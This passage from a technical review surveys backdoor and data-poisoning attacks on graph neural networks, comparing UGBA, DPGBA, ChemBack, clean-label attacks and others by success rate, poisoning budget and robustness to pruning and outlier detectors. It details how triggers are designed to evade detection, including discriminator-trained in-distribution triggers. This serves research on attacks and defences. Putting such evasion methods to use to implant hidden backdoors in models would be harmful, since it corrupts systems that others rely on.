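UGBA's advantage is large and consistent under pruning, but without a defence it is less general than it appears from the averages. On Cora, GTA did as well as UGBA against a GCN (98.9% and 98.8%) and better against GraphSAGE (99.5% and 92.7%). GTA's average was lower only because its results against GAT varied widely, with a mean of 72.3% and a standard deviation of 27.7 points. Results on Flickr were similar. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA did better against all three models, by between 6 and 36 points.

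UGBA also did better against all three on Pubmed, although the two published averages without a defense don't match the results for the individual models. Those results average 97.4% for UGBA and 92.2% for GTA, about five points above the published figures. The gap between the attacks is about the same either way.

UGBA's higher ASR on OGB-arxiv came with a small loss of clean accuracy, which was 64.1%, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on clean data. GTA caused no loss there. On the other graphs, UGBA's clean accuracy was within a third of a percentage point of the clean model's or slightly above it.

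The attack also worked against two models built to resist graph tampering in general. GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, and RobustGCN represents nodes as probability distributions to limit the effect of noise. UGBA's ASR on OGB-arxiv was 96.9% against GNNGuard and 95.4% against RobustGCN.

Triggers could be small as well. On OGB-arxiv, a single trigger node gave an ASR of 83.0% and two nodes gave 98.9%, but using three to five did not improve it further. With pruning and label discarding, one node gave 65.2%, two gave 94.0% and five gave 89.0%.

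### Node selection or a better trigger?

UGBA differs from earlier attacks in both its choice of nodes and its triggers. To separate the effects, Dai and colleagues tested UGBA on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv with random node selection, without the similarity penalty, and with both changes. They presented the results only as a chart.

With random selection, ASR was lower and varied more between runs, with or without a defence. Removing the penalty weakened the attack most under pruning with label discarding, where the full attack did far better than both versions without the penalty. The penalty therefore accounts for most of UGBA's resistance to pruning, while node selection makes the attack more reliable. On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's lead over the older attacks was widest at the smallest budgets in a tested range of 80 to 480 nodes. The researchers attribute this to node selection, but UGBA's triggers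 also differ from those of the older attacks.

The same problem affects the comparison with the attack by Sheng and colleagues, which places triggers on central nodes. On Pubmed with a GCN victim, that attack had an ASR of 55.1%, compared with 96.3% for UGBA. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to their clustering, although the two attacks also use different triggers.

A later experiment suggests that the trigger matters more than the choice of nodes to poison. Zhang, Ma and Dai tested several older attacks with a new selection rule that favours nodes whose class a clean model is unsure about. Averaged over three victim models, UGBA's ASR changed by less than one point on each of four graphs. GTA's change ranged from a loss of about two points on Cora to a gain of about four on Flickr. Their own attack, which uses the same selection rule but a different trigger, beat both by at least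 25 points on every graph. The attacker in these tests could poison only correctly labelled nodes of the target class. UGBA's original method of clustering the other classes doesn't apply there, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well that method works in its intended setting.

The same study shows that poisoning more nodes can eventually add little to an attack's success. In this restricted setting, UGBA's ASR on Cora rose from 15.3% with 10 poisoned nodes to 62.2% with 30, but reached only 63.2% with 50. The newer attack's ASR rose from 65.2% with 10 nodes to 96.1% with 50. Beyond about 30 nodes, then, UGBA's trigger, rather than the poisoning budget, limited its success.

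### Two ways to state the same budget

A budget of 160 nodes on OGB-arxiv is 0.09% of the graph and about 0.9% of the labelled nodes. The table's figures are based on a tenth of all nodes having labels. If the tenth refers only to the training graph, which contains 80% of the nodes, the last two columns are a quarter higher.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | Relative to all nodes | Relative to labelled nodes | Relative to the labelled nodes of an average class |
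|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 0.37% | 3.7% | 26% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 0.20% | 2.0% | 6% |
| Flickr | 80 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 6% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 38% |

The size of the budget relative to the number of labelled nodes is a better guide to its effect on what the model learns than its share of all nodes. An unlabelled node contributes no term to the training loss and affects the model only through the neighbours it passes information to. Adding a million unlabelled nodes to the graph would make the budget a far smaller share of all nodes, but the trigger would carry the same weight in the loss. UGBA poisons previously unlabelled nodes and labels them, so each one adds a term to the loss.

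The last column compares the budget with the number of genuine labelled examples in an average class. On OGB-arxiv, an average class has about 420 labelled nodes, and the attacker adds 160 more that all carry a trigger. The true proportion depends on the size of the target class, which can vary a lot. Even so, the comparison makes it less surprising that poisoning such a small part of the graph can implant a backdoor.

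The choice of denominator also affects how stealthy the attack looks. About 1 in 850 nodes in the OGB-arxiv training graph is poisoned, but among labeled nodes the rate is about 1 in 100. Neither rate includes the 480 trigger nodes, three per trigger, that the attacker adds to the graph.

### Why rates from other tasks are not comparable

Some attacks on link prediction use even smaller budgets. Link prediction models predict whether two nodes are or should be connected, for example to suggest friends on a social network. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (Sun, Dai and Wu, 2024) uses a single new node as the trigger. The attacker connects it to both nodes of some unlinked pairs and labels those pairs as linked. Later, connecting the trigger node to any other unlinked pair should make the model predict a link. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, ASR ranged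 from 74.8% to 99.2% across four models and four graphs.

That rate is the number of poisoned pairs divided by the number of nodes. On Cora it amounts to about five pairs, and three of the four models still had an ASR above 91%. Those five pairs are about 0.1% of Cora's 5,429 edges and 0.00015% of its 3.7 million possible pairs. In node classification, the attacker poisons nodes, and the rate is the share of nodes poisoned.

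The low rate also depends on a conspicuous trigger. Sun and colleagues gave the trigger node the rarest features in the dataset so that it would differ from ordinary nodes, and they connected every poisoned pair to that same node. This makes the trigger easy to learn but presumably also easy to find. They did not test any defences.

Some of the reported success might occur even without poisoning. The models in this study predict a link when two nodes have similar representations, and attaching the same new node to both is likely to make those representations more similar. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the trigger works on a clean model, so it's unclear how much the poisoning adds.

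Papers on the same task can also define success rate differently. *Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) used a poisoning rate of 10% and counted success only among links that a clean model had predicted correctly. Sun and colleagues counted every pair with a trigger. On Cora with one common model, they reported an ASR of 99.0% at a poisoning rate of 1%, compared with 81.3% for Link-Backdoor. They took the Link-Backdoor figure from its paper without rerunning the attack, so the comparison doesn't show that their attack needs only a tenth of the poisoning rate.

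Their experiments do support one of UGBA's premises, that choosing what to poison matters more on large graphs. They poisoned pairs whose nodes had few non-zero features, expecting such pairs to interfere least with the trigger. This clearly outperformed random selection on the two larger graphs but made little difference on Cora and CiteSeer, where most pairs have few non-zero features anyway.

In graph classification, every training graph normally has a label, so the poisoning rate is already a share of labelled examples. *BadImplant* reports an ASR above 99% with 1% of the training graphs poisoned, in a test on images converted to graphs. Raising the rate to 30% brought ASR to 100% but reduced clean accuracy from 52.0% to 41.2%. The 1% rate is more comparable to UGBA's 0.9% of labelled nodes than to its 0.09% of all nodes. The attacks still differ, because a node's ordinary neighbours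 dilute the trigger in UGBA, while the rest of the graph dilutes it in *BadImplant*.

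## 2024 to 2026: triggers that resemble ordinary data

UGBA trains its triggers to have features similar to those of the node they attach to. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that these triggers were still easy to spot because their feature values were unusually large. It then introduced an attack with in-distribution triggers, whose features are statistically hard to distinguish from those of ordinary nodes.

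### Why triggers drift to extreme values

Extreme feature values stand out in the training data, so a model links them to the target class more easily than ordinary ones. A trigger generator trained only for attack success therefore tends to produce them. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues plotted Pubmed's nodes along the two directions in which their features vary most, the triggers of GTA and UGBA lay far from the real nodes.

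UGBA's similarity penalty doesn't prevent trigger nodes from having unusually large feature values, because cosine similarity ignores magnitude. Suppose a node and its four neighbours all have the features (0.2, 0.1), and an attacker attaches one trigger node with the features (20, 10). The cosine similarity between the trigger node and the attacked node is 1, the maximum, so pruning by cosine similarity would leave the trigger in place. But in a layer that takes a plain average over a node and its neighbours, the attacked node's first feature rises from 0.2 to 3.5.

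Zhang, Lin and colleagues detected such triggers with DOMINANT, an outlier detector based on an autoencoder, which is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. Ordinary nodes make up nearly all of the training data, so the network reconstructs them well and makes larger errors on unusual ones. DOMINANT combines the error on a node's features with the error on its connections. The magnitude of a feature now matters, because a value of 20 that is reconstructed as 0.2 produces a large error.

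In a test on Pubmed, the researchers trained DOMINANT on the poisoned graph, deleted the 3% of nodes with the highest error, and then applied the same threshold to the triggered test nodes. The attack success rate (ASR) fell to 0%, from 86.6% for GTA and 92.3% for UGBA. The attacker had added 120 trigger nodes to a training graph of about 15,800 nodes, so the defender deleted roughly four nodes for every trigger node. Even so, clean accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points.

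An ASR of exactly zero is lower than ordinary error would produce. A clean Pubmed model misclassifies about 15% of test nodes, and some of those errors should fall in the target class. The researchers probably counted every test node that lost its trigger as a failed attack. Later reruns also gave different results. *Attack by Yourself* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that UGBA had an ASR of 86.6% on Cora after outlier detection with DOMINANT.

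SBA-Gen, whose trigger features follow the distribution of real node features, was almost unaffected by the detector. But its attack success rate was only 32.0%, about what random guessing among Pubmed's three classes would give.

### Making ordinary triggers easier to memorise

Zhang, Lin and colleagues propose DPGBA (distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack), which trains a trigger generator against a discriminator. The discriminator, a GCN, learns to distinguish real nodes from trigger nodes, while the generator learns to produce trigger nodes that the discriminator classifies as real. Because real datasets contain outliers that the generator could imitate, the attacker first runs DOMINANT on the clean graph and uses only nodes with typical reconstruction errors as the discriminator's real examples.

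This constraint lowered the attack success rate below that of GTA and UGBA, because the victim model no longer had an obvious pattern to learn. The researchers restored it with further loss terms. The full objective is to minimise over the generator g, and maximise over the discriminator D,

A + αS + βM

where

A = Σ exp(−p(v)) · ℓ( f(v + g(v); θ′), t )

S = Σ log D(u) over typical real nodes + Σ log( 1 − D(u) ) over trigger nodes

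M = − Σ s(v, w) − Σ log[ s(v, a) / ( s(v, a) + Σ s(v, b) ) ]

A is the usual attack loss on a surrogate model with parameters θ′, and p(v) is the probability that the surrogate assigns node v to the target class t once v carries its trigger. The factor exp(−p(v)) falls from 1 to 0.37 as p(v) rises from 0 to 1, so nodes on which the attack is not yet working count more in the generator's training.

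S rewards the discriminator for telling the two kinds of node apart and the generator for preventing this. The weight α controls how strongly the attacker enforces resemblance.

M makes the triggers easier to memorise. Here s is the cosine similarity between the surrogate's representations of two nodes. Nodes v and w both carry triggers, a is a labelled node of the target class, and b is a labelled node of another class. The first sum makes the representations of all triggered nodes similar, so the trigger has to outweigh each node's own features. The second moves triggered nodes closer to the target class and away from the others. DPGBA thus does without extreme features but still produces a consistent pattern in the model's representations.

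In DPGBA, the attacker updates the discriminator 20 times for each update of the generator. Training took 60.6 seconds on OGB-arxiv, about 45% longer than UGBA took. Unlike UGBA, DPGBA chooses its poisoned nodes at random.

*HeteroHBA* uses a more direct method for heterogeneous graphs. It rescales each trigger node's generated features to match the statistics of clean data, and a separate loss discourages triggers from all having the same connections. Matching summary statistics is a weaker condition than passing a trained discriminator, because features can have the right mean and variance and still form unusual combinations.

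### DPGBA's results and budgets

The table gives the average ASR over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT victims, first without a defence and then with outlier detection.

| Graph | Poisoned nodes | Poisoned nodes in the UGBA paper | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 10 | 91.6%, 0% | 95.1%, 0% | 96.7%, 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 40 | 88.1%, 0% | 92.5%, 0% | 92.6%, 91.8% |
| Flickr | 160 | 80 | 88.6%, 0% | 94.9%, 0% | 96.4%, 94.8% |
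| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 160 | 92.5%, 0% | 98.2%, 0% | 95.1%, 92.4% |

Outlier detection lowered DPGBA's ASR by less than three points on every graph, and clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the clean model's. But the budgets on the two large graphs are much bigger than those Dai and colleagues used. On OGB-arxiv, the attacks used 565 poisoned nodes, while an average class has about 420 genuine labelled nodes. All attacks in the table had the same budget, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show that in-distribution triggers work with as few poisoned nodes as UGBA needed in 2023. The larger budget may also explain why GTA did so much better here than in 2023, when its ASR on OGB-arxiv was 75.0%.

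Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested smaller budgets of 40 to 200 nodes on Flickr, and DPGBA's success rose with the budget. They presented those results only as a chart.

To separate the effects of the two additions, the researchers removed each in turn on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. Without the discriminator, ASR was about the same as for the full attack when there was no defence, but outlier detection removed almost all of the triggers. Without the memorisation terms, ASR was lower both with and without the defence. The second result shows how stealth alone reduces ASR, since that version has in-distribution triggers and nothing to compensate for them. Results on Flickr were consistent with this. With no defence, raising α reduced ASR and raising β increased it. To survive outlier detection, the researchers recommend an α of at least 1 and a β close to it. They published these results too only as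 charts, so the size of the reduction is hard to judge.

DPGBA also kept an ASR of at least 90.9% against five other outlier detectors on all four graphs. However, most of these rely on autoencoders, as does DOMINANT, which the attacker used to choose the nodes that the triggers imitate. A detector that works on a different principle would be a harder test.

A trigger node that looks ordinary for the dataset as a whole can still be pruned if it differs from the node it attaches to, as a typical biology paper would if attached to a physics paper. For their pruning test, Zhang, Lin and colleagues therefore added UGBA's similarity penalty to DPGBA. ASR was then between 88.6% and 94.7%, 0.5 to 5 points below UGBA's on each graph.

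### Triggers taken from the attacked graph

Li and colleagues start from real pieces of the graph instead of training a generator to imitate them. They also aim to make the model classify the same node as any class the attacker chooses, by changing the trigger. Attacks that use generators do this poorly. On Flickr, UGBA's attack success rate fell from 99.7% with one target class to 24.7% with all seven.

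The attacker samples several hundred small subgraphs around random unlabelled nodes, attaches each one to the nodes chosen for poisoning, and measures how much it changes a clean GCN's average predicted probability for each class. A subgraph that raises a class's probability by more than 0.2 becomes a candidate trigger for that class, and the attacker keeps up to 40 per class. To attack a node, the attacker picks the trigger whose features are most similar to the node's and connects the two through their most similar nodes.

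The triggers don't remain exact copies, because the attacker then optimises the whole pool against a surrogate model, with a similarity penalty like UGBA's. Li and colleagues argue that starting from real data preserves the feature distribution, but the later optimisation could move features away from it.

The next table shows ASR without a defence, with outlier detection and with pruning, in that order. Each figure is an average across runs that use each class in turn as the target, so it isn't comparable with DPGBA's own results above.

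| Graph | Target classes | Poisoned nodes | DPGBA | Subgraph pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 100 | 87.3%, 87.9%, 84.3% | 97.4%, 96.8%, 93.5% |
| Flickr | 7 | 300 | 53.5%, 79.7%, 68.6% | 90.4%, 89.6%, 90.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 40 | 800 | 68.8%, 54.1%, 13.0% | 83.8%, 83.4%, 84.1% |

The pool attack barely changes under either defence. DPGBA collapses under pruning on OGB-arxiv, which is consistent with the idea that a trigger can look ordinary without resembling its neighbour. Its results on Flickr are harder to interpret, because it did better with a defence than without one.

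The budgets are again large, although the attacker has to divide them among the classes. On Cora, the budget of 100 poisoned nodes is ten times that in the DPGBA paper, but allows only about 14 nodes per class.

Real features made the attack more successful as well as harder to detect. When Li and colleagues replaced the initial features with random ones on Flickr, ASR without a defence fell from 89.4% to 61.5%. Randomising the initial connections reduced it only to 82.0%. Making a trigger resemble real data therefore need not weaken it, if the attacker can search that data for patterns already associated with the target class.

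### Whole graphs and the price of resemblance

Hiding a trigger is harder when the model classifies whole graphs, many of which are small. The average molecule in the AIDS dataset has about 16 atoms, so a four-node trigger takes up about a quarter of it. In *Stealthy Yet Effective*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used SIGNET, an anomaly detector for whole graphs, to test several earlier attacks and found that most were easy to detect.

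Detectability here is measured by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random poisoned graph a higher anomaly score than a random clean one. An AUC of 50% means the detector does no better than chance. On the AIDS dataset, GTA had an AUC of 99.3%. An attack that used the rarest small pattern in the data as its trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 92.7% and an AUC of 99.7%. Using a common pattern instead lowered the AUC to 89.4%, but it also lowered the ASR to 56.1%.

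DPSBA replaces four influential nodes of each poisoned graph with a generated trigger. One network generates the trigger's connections and another its features, and each trains against its own discriminator. DPSBA is a clean-label attack that mainly poisons graphs that a clean model classifies with low confidence.

The results below are for a GCN, with 5% of the training graphs poisoned.

| Dataset | GTA, ASR | GTA, AUC | DPSBA, ASR | DPSBA, AUC |
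|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | 73.2% | 78.2% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| AIDS | 93.2% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 72.7% |
| FRANKENSTEIN | 99.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 69.0% |
| ENZYMES | 95.3% | 71.2% | 96.7% | 66.1% |

DPSBA matched GTA's attack success and was harder to detect on every dataset, but a detector could still do clearly better than chance. Two other detectors gave opposite results on AIDS. OCGIN had an AUC of 86.5%, while GLocalKD scored clean graphs as more anomalous than poisoned ones.

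Wang and colleagues also gave figures for how much stealth reduces attack success, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues had shown only in charts. Without the discriminators, DPSBA had an ASR of 99.5% and an AUC of 93.7% on AIDS. Adding them lowered ASR by 4.7 points and AUC by 21 points. On PROTEINS, ASR fell much more, from 90.9% to 73.9%, while AUC fell from 90.2% to 60.1%. Larger triggers raised both ASR and AUC.

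Detection did not always stop the attack. Wang and colleagues used SIGNET to remove the most anomalous 5% of the AIDS training graphs before training. They report that DPSBA succeeded almost as often even when the filter caught most of the poisoned graphs, because the model could still learn the trigger from the few that remained.

### Limits on feature changes

Some attacks add no nodes and only change the features of existing ones. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026) points out that pruning and outlier detection work only against particular attacks that attach subgraphs, so they do not defend against attacks that only change features.

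ABARC, the attack in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, changes features under explicit limits instead of training a discriminator. For whole graphs, the attacker picks a fifth of the nodes at random and leaves the connections alone. The attacker sets each feature of these nodes to its average over the graph, then raises it as far as three rules allow:

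- The altered graph's features must keep a minimum cosine similarity to the original ones.
- Each value must stay between the smallest and largest values already present.
- Each value must be of the right type, so an atomic number has to be an integer.

Without a defence, ABARC's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 96.4% on three datasets, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.64 points. Under a version of randomised smoothing that deletes random nodes and features, its ASR was between 94.0% and 98.2%, compared with 71.4% to 89.3% for GTA. ASR fell noticeably as the researchers raised the minimum similarity from 0.3 to 0.99. They used 0.5 in the main tests, which permits substantial changes.

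These rules check each value separately, so they do not catch impossible combinations. In the paper's example, a molecule has ten atoms, and each atom's features include its atomic number and two-dimensional position. The attack gives two atoms identical features, all within the allowed ranges, which places both atoms at the same point in space.

ABARC's attack on single nodes sets the most important 30% of features to a common value and cuts edges to dissimilar neighbours so that they dilute the trigger less. On Cora, 30% is about 430 word features. If they all become 1, a paper must contain at least 108 words from the dataset's dictionary to keep a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its original features. Most Cora papers contain far fewer, so a similarity threshold of 0.5 appears incompatible with the 30% setting. Changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 had almost no effect on the node attack's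 success, which suggests that the threshold did little to limit the attack. The experiments tested ABARC against randomised smoothing and Neural Cleanse, but not against an outlier detector such as DOMINANT.

### Molecules that have to be chemically valid

In chemistry, a defender can test directly whether a graph represents a possible molecule. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that real systems check molecules before training on them, while most attack papers assume that every altered graph is accepted for training. The paper formalises these checks as ChemGuard.

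A molecular record contains a graph and a line of text that encodes the same molecule. ChemGuard rejects a record if standard chemistry software can't read the text as a valid molecule, with permissible bonds for every atom. It also rejects the record if the graph rebuilt from that text has different atoms or bonds from the submitted one. It checks both training molecules and triggered test molecules, and a rejected test molecule counts as a failed attack.

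The researchers adapted earlier attacks to choose atoms with room for another bond, giving those attacks a fair chance of passing. They tried to poison 10% of the training molecules in datasets on blood–brain barrier penetration (BBBP), enzyme inhibition (BACE), side effects (SIDER) and toxicity (Tox21). The table gives ASR against a GCN before and after ChemGuard. The figures in brackets are the share of poisoned training molecules that passed.

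| Dataset | UGBA | DPGBA | ChemBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 60.7%, 47.8% (13%) | 69.2%, 52.9% (10%) | 69.4%, 69.4% (100%) |
| BACE | 67.2%, 15.4% (10%) | 55.7%, 16.5% (11%) | 98.9%, 98.9% (100%) |
| SIDER | 86.2%, 53.1% (9%) | 49.7%, 45.3% (5%) | 99.2%, 99.2% (100%) |
| Tox21 | 97.1%, 22.8% (24%) | 52.8%, 18.5% (26%) | 81.8%, 81.8% (100%) |

DPGBA's triggers passed the validity check more often than UGBA's on two datasets and less often on the other two, so making triggers statistically similar to the data did little to make the molecules valid.

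The fall in ASR is less general than it appears from the table. On Tox21, UGBA's ASR under ChemGuard was 22.8% with a GCN but above 95% with each of four other architectures. Rejected test molecules count as failures, so more than 95% of the triggered molecules must have passed ChemGuard's check in those four tests. The check doesn't depend on the victim's architecture, so if the triggers were the same, rejection at test time can't explain the GCN's low ASR. The GCN more likely failed to learn the backdoor from the few poisoned molecules that got into training, while the other models learned it. ChemGuard therefore reduces the number of poisoned examples, but those that remain may still be enough to implant a backdoor.

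ChemBack, the researchers' own attack, uses triggers that keep molecules chemically valid, and it needs no surrogate model. The attacker collects small chemical structures from the training data, attaches them to other molecules by a single bond and discards every result that ChemGuard would reject, so all of the submitted molecules pass. Among the valid options, the attacker prefers those most similar to a clean molecule of the target class, then gives the poisoned molecules the target label. The attack measures similarity with the Tanimoto score, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number found in either.

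Preferring triggers that resemble ordinary data barely affected ChemBack's attack success rate (ASR) on BACE, which was 98.9% with the preference and 97.9% without it. The preference made a large difference against Spectral Signatures, a defence that removes training examples with unusual representations inside the model. ASR then stayed at 97.8% with the preference but fell to 42.4% without it. Stealth reduced DPSBA's ASR much more on PROTEINS, but ChemBack had twice DPSBA's poisoning rate and could change labels, both of which make a trigger easier to learn.

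Another sign of ChemBack was a drop in clean accuracy, from 86.3% to 81.1% on BBBP but by only about one point on BACE and Tox21. Nguyen and colleagues caution that ChemGuard checks only basic validity, not whether a molecule could be synthesised, and that it doesn't replace review by a chemist.

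## 2022 to 2026: attacks that leave labels unchanged

ChemBack's molecules are chemically valid, but the attacker gives them false labels, which anyone can discover by repeating the laboratory test on one of them. Clean-label attacks avoid this by poisoning only examples that are already correctly labeled or have no label.

### Why a wrong label is a trace

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed how easily a defender can find mislabelled images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to check 50,000 training images, 100 of which were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, whereas a random 300 would include fewer than one poisoned image on average.

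They then tried poisoning only images that already belonged to the target class, and the attack failed. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one class. The images' ordinary features already explained their labels, as with correctly labelled nodes.

Leaving the label unchanged reduces a poisoned example's influence on training. With the usual cross-entropy loss, an example pushes up the score of its labelled class in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. The push is 0.95 for a mislabelled example with p = 0.05, which is 19 times the push of 0.05 for a correctly labelled example with p = 0.95.

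Turner and colleagues solved this by making the poisoned images harder to classify. They either blended each image slightly towards another class or added a small perturbation that misled a separate classifier. The labels still looked right to people, but the trigger was now the easier pattern for the model to learn. *Checkerboard* (2026), an attack on image models, still describes correct labels as having a drawback.

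By contrast, *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) changes only labels and uses features already in the graph as the trigger. It reports an attack success rate of up to 97% with under 5% of the data poisoned.

### The first result on whole graphs

In *Clean-label Backdoor Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Xu and Picek (2022) used the random triggers of SBA but inserted them only into training graphs of the target class. The poisoning rate was 10%, and the trigger was a fifth the size of an average graph. On NCI1, a set of compounds screened for activity against cancer cells, ASR was 98.47% with a GCN and 97.62% with GIN. On MUTAG, a set of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, ASR was 87.83% with the GCN and 84.86% with GIN. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

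This contradicts the result for images, since Xu and Picek did nothing to make the poisoned graphs harder to classify. They suggest that a GNN recognises a class by several characteristic substructures and learns the trigger as another one.

The trigger was also very distinctive. An average NCI1 compound has about 30 atoms and 32 bonds. The trigger had six nodes, a fifth of the molecule, and each pair had an 80% chance of being connected, which gives about 12 connections. The labels were correct, but a check for dense clusters or impossible bonds might have exposed the attack. Xu and Picek proposed a different filter, which flags graphs that lack the usual substructures of their class, but left testing it to future work. They also didn't report how often the trigger changes a clean model's prediction, which matters in tasks with only two classes.

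Later clean-label attacks, such as DPSBA, made the trigger less conspicuous. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses a type of node that occurs naturally in the data as its trigger.

Random triggers did not work against single-node classification. When Zhang, Ma and Dai attached random three-node triggers to correctly labelled nodes, ASR was about 20% on Pubmed and close to zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. The trigger no longer makes up a fifth of the input, and the node's ordinary neighbours dilute it.

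### What correct labels cost

*A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (Xing, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares clean-label and dirty-label versions of the same attack. The attacker finds the best-connected node of the target class and copies its largest feature values into the same positions in other nodes of that class. The attacker needs no surrogate model. In the dirty-label version, the attacker poisons randomly chosen nodes and changes their labels.

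The table shows ASR with a GraphSAGE victim, averaged over runs that use each class in turn as the target.

| Graph | Clean-label | Dirty-label | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 80.4% | 95.8% | 15.4 |
| Citeseer | 98.1% | 99.5% | 1.4 |
| Pubmed | 76.0% | 82.2% | 6.2 |
| Flickr | 98.8% | 99.5% | 0.7 |

The drop in attack success from leaving labels unchanged therefore depends heavily on the graph, and also on the target class. For one class of Cora, the clean-label version succeeded 47.6% of the time and the dirty-label version 98.5%.

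A clean-label attacker also has fewer nodes to choose from. Xing and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 4%. If this refers to all training nodes, the attacker poisons five or six of the 20 labelled nodes in the target class on Cora. On Flickr, 4% is 1,785 nodes, more than the smallest class contains. The small difference on Flickr may come from the attacker poisoning almost every node in some classes.

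Pruning dissimilar edges made this attack stronger. In one test on Cora, pruning raised ASR for the same difficult class from 58.5% to 91.5%. The trigger is in the node's own features, so pruning removes only genuine neighbours that would have diluted it.

### PerCBA: poisoning unlabelled nodes

*PerCBA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids the shortage of labelled nodes by poisoning unlabelled ones. The attacker prefers nodes with no links but, if there are too few, takes the least central nodes and cuts their links.

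The trigger sets 60 features of each poisoned node to 1. The attacker then adds a perturbation that moves the node's internal representation close to that of a genuine target-class node:

σ = the σ that minimises ‖ r(u + σ) − r(s) ‖, with the size of the altered features limited

Here u is the node with its trigger, s is a target-class node, and r is the victim model without its final layer. The attacker finds σ by repeated small steps, changing 20% of the features. The attacker wants training to place nodes with the trigger on the target class's side of the decision boundary.

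Each attack below poisoned 100 nodes. DBLP is a citation network, and Physics is a network of co-authors.

| Graph | Share poisoned | ASR, GCN | ASR, GAT | ASR, GraphSAGE | Clean accuracy of GCN, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.6% | 60.20% | 41.51% | 89.60% | 73.8%, 70.8% |
| Citeseer | 3.0% | 34.08% | 47.00% | 70.34% | 66.3%, 65.9% |
| Pubmed | 2.5% | 71.01% | 43.08% | 91.85% | 72.1%, 69.9% |
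| DBLP | 0.5% | 89.62% | 86.52% | 96.25% | 78.5%, 76.2% |
| Physics | 0.2% | 90.48% | 49.92% | 83.45% | 91.2%, 90.2% |

At most 9.1% of clean test nodes were misclassified into the target class, so ordinary error explains little of the attack's success. But the attack was unreliable, with an attack success rate (ASR) on Cora that ranged from 39% to 79% depending on the target class. Perturbing 40% of the features instead of 10% raised ASR from 24% to 72% but lowered clean accuracy from 69% to 63%.

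PerCBA also requires much more access than the other node attacks. Yang, Li and colleagues pre-trained the victim model, used it to compute the perturbations, and then fine-tuned it on the poisoned graph. An attacker who can only alter data would not have the victim model's parameters.

The poisoning rates are also misleading, because the attacker perturbs all the other unlabelled nodes too. Poisoned nodes receive a share 1 − k of the perturbation and the others receive k. The paper calls k small, but its recommended settings make k at least 0.31, so the supposedly clean nodes are perturbed at least about 45% as strongly as the poisoned ones.

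It is also unclear how the isolated nodes could affect what the model learns. In ordinary GCN training, an unlabelled node with no links has no term in the loss and passes no information to other nodes. The effect may come from the perturbed nodes that still have links, or from a training method that gives unlabelled nodes provisional labels, but the paper doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

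### CGBA: uncertain nodes with few neighbours

Xia, Zhao and colleagues, in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (2025), return to labelled nodes but choose them more carefully. Their attack is called CGBA, a name that Xing and colleagues also use for theirs. The attacker trains a surrogate GCN and scores each node of the target class:

score(v) = −( p(v) + β · degree(v) )

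Here p(v) is the surrogate's confidence that v belongs to the target class. The attacker poisons the nodes with the highest scores, which are those with low confidence and few neighbours. The model learns to rely more on the trigger when a node is otherwise hard to classify, and poisoning nodes with few neighbours does less damage to clean accuracy. With β at 0.01, ten extra neighbours lower the score as much as an extra 0.1 of confidence.

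CGBA overwrites 5% of the features in every poisoned node with the same set of values and adds no nodes. A small network learns these values to raise the surrogate model's confidence in the target class, while two penalties keep each poisoned node similar to its neighbours and to its original version.

The attacker overwrites the features that GraphLIME rates as most important. Xia and colleagues found that this worked much better than overwriting random features, but in the dirty-label tests by Xu and colleagues, the most important features had no such advantage. One possible reason is that overwriting important features also removes ordinary evidence for the label, much as the perturbations did for images.

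The attack poisoned 2% of the training nodes on Cora and Citeseer and 1% on Pubmed. With 70% of each graph used for training, that was about 38, 47 and 138 nodes. With a GCN, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98.89% on Cora and Citeseer and 96.67% on Pubmed. Across three graphs and four architectures, ASR ranged from 93.89% to 100%, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.41 points. Randomly generated triggers on random nodes reached an ASR of only 41% to 83%. On Pubmed, halving the poisoning rate to 0.5% still gave an ASR of 96.94%.

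Pruning reduced CGBA's average ASR by less than two points, but this is a weak test because one of the attack's penalties controls the same similarity between neighbours that pruning uses. Xia and colleagues did not test an outlier detector or report how the trigger affects a clean model. The trigger's values are designed to look like strong evidence for the target class, so some of the attack's success might occur without any poisoning.

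### Poisoning the inner prediction logic

CGBA changes the features of existing nodes, which an attacker may not be able to do. Zhang, Ma and Dai let the attacker add only new trigger nodes. They set out to explain why older attacks perform poorly under this rule when labels stay correct.

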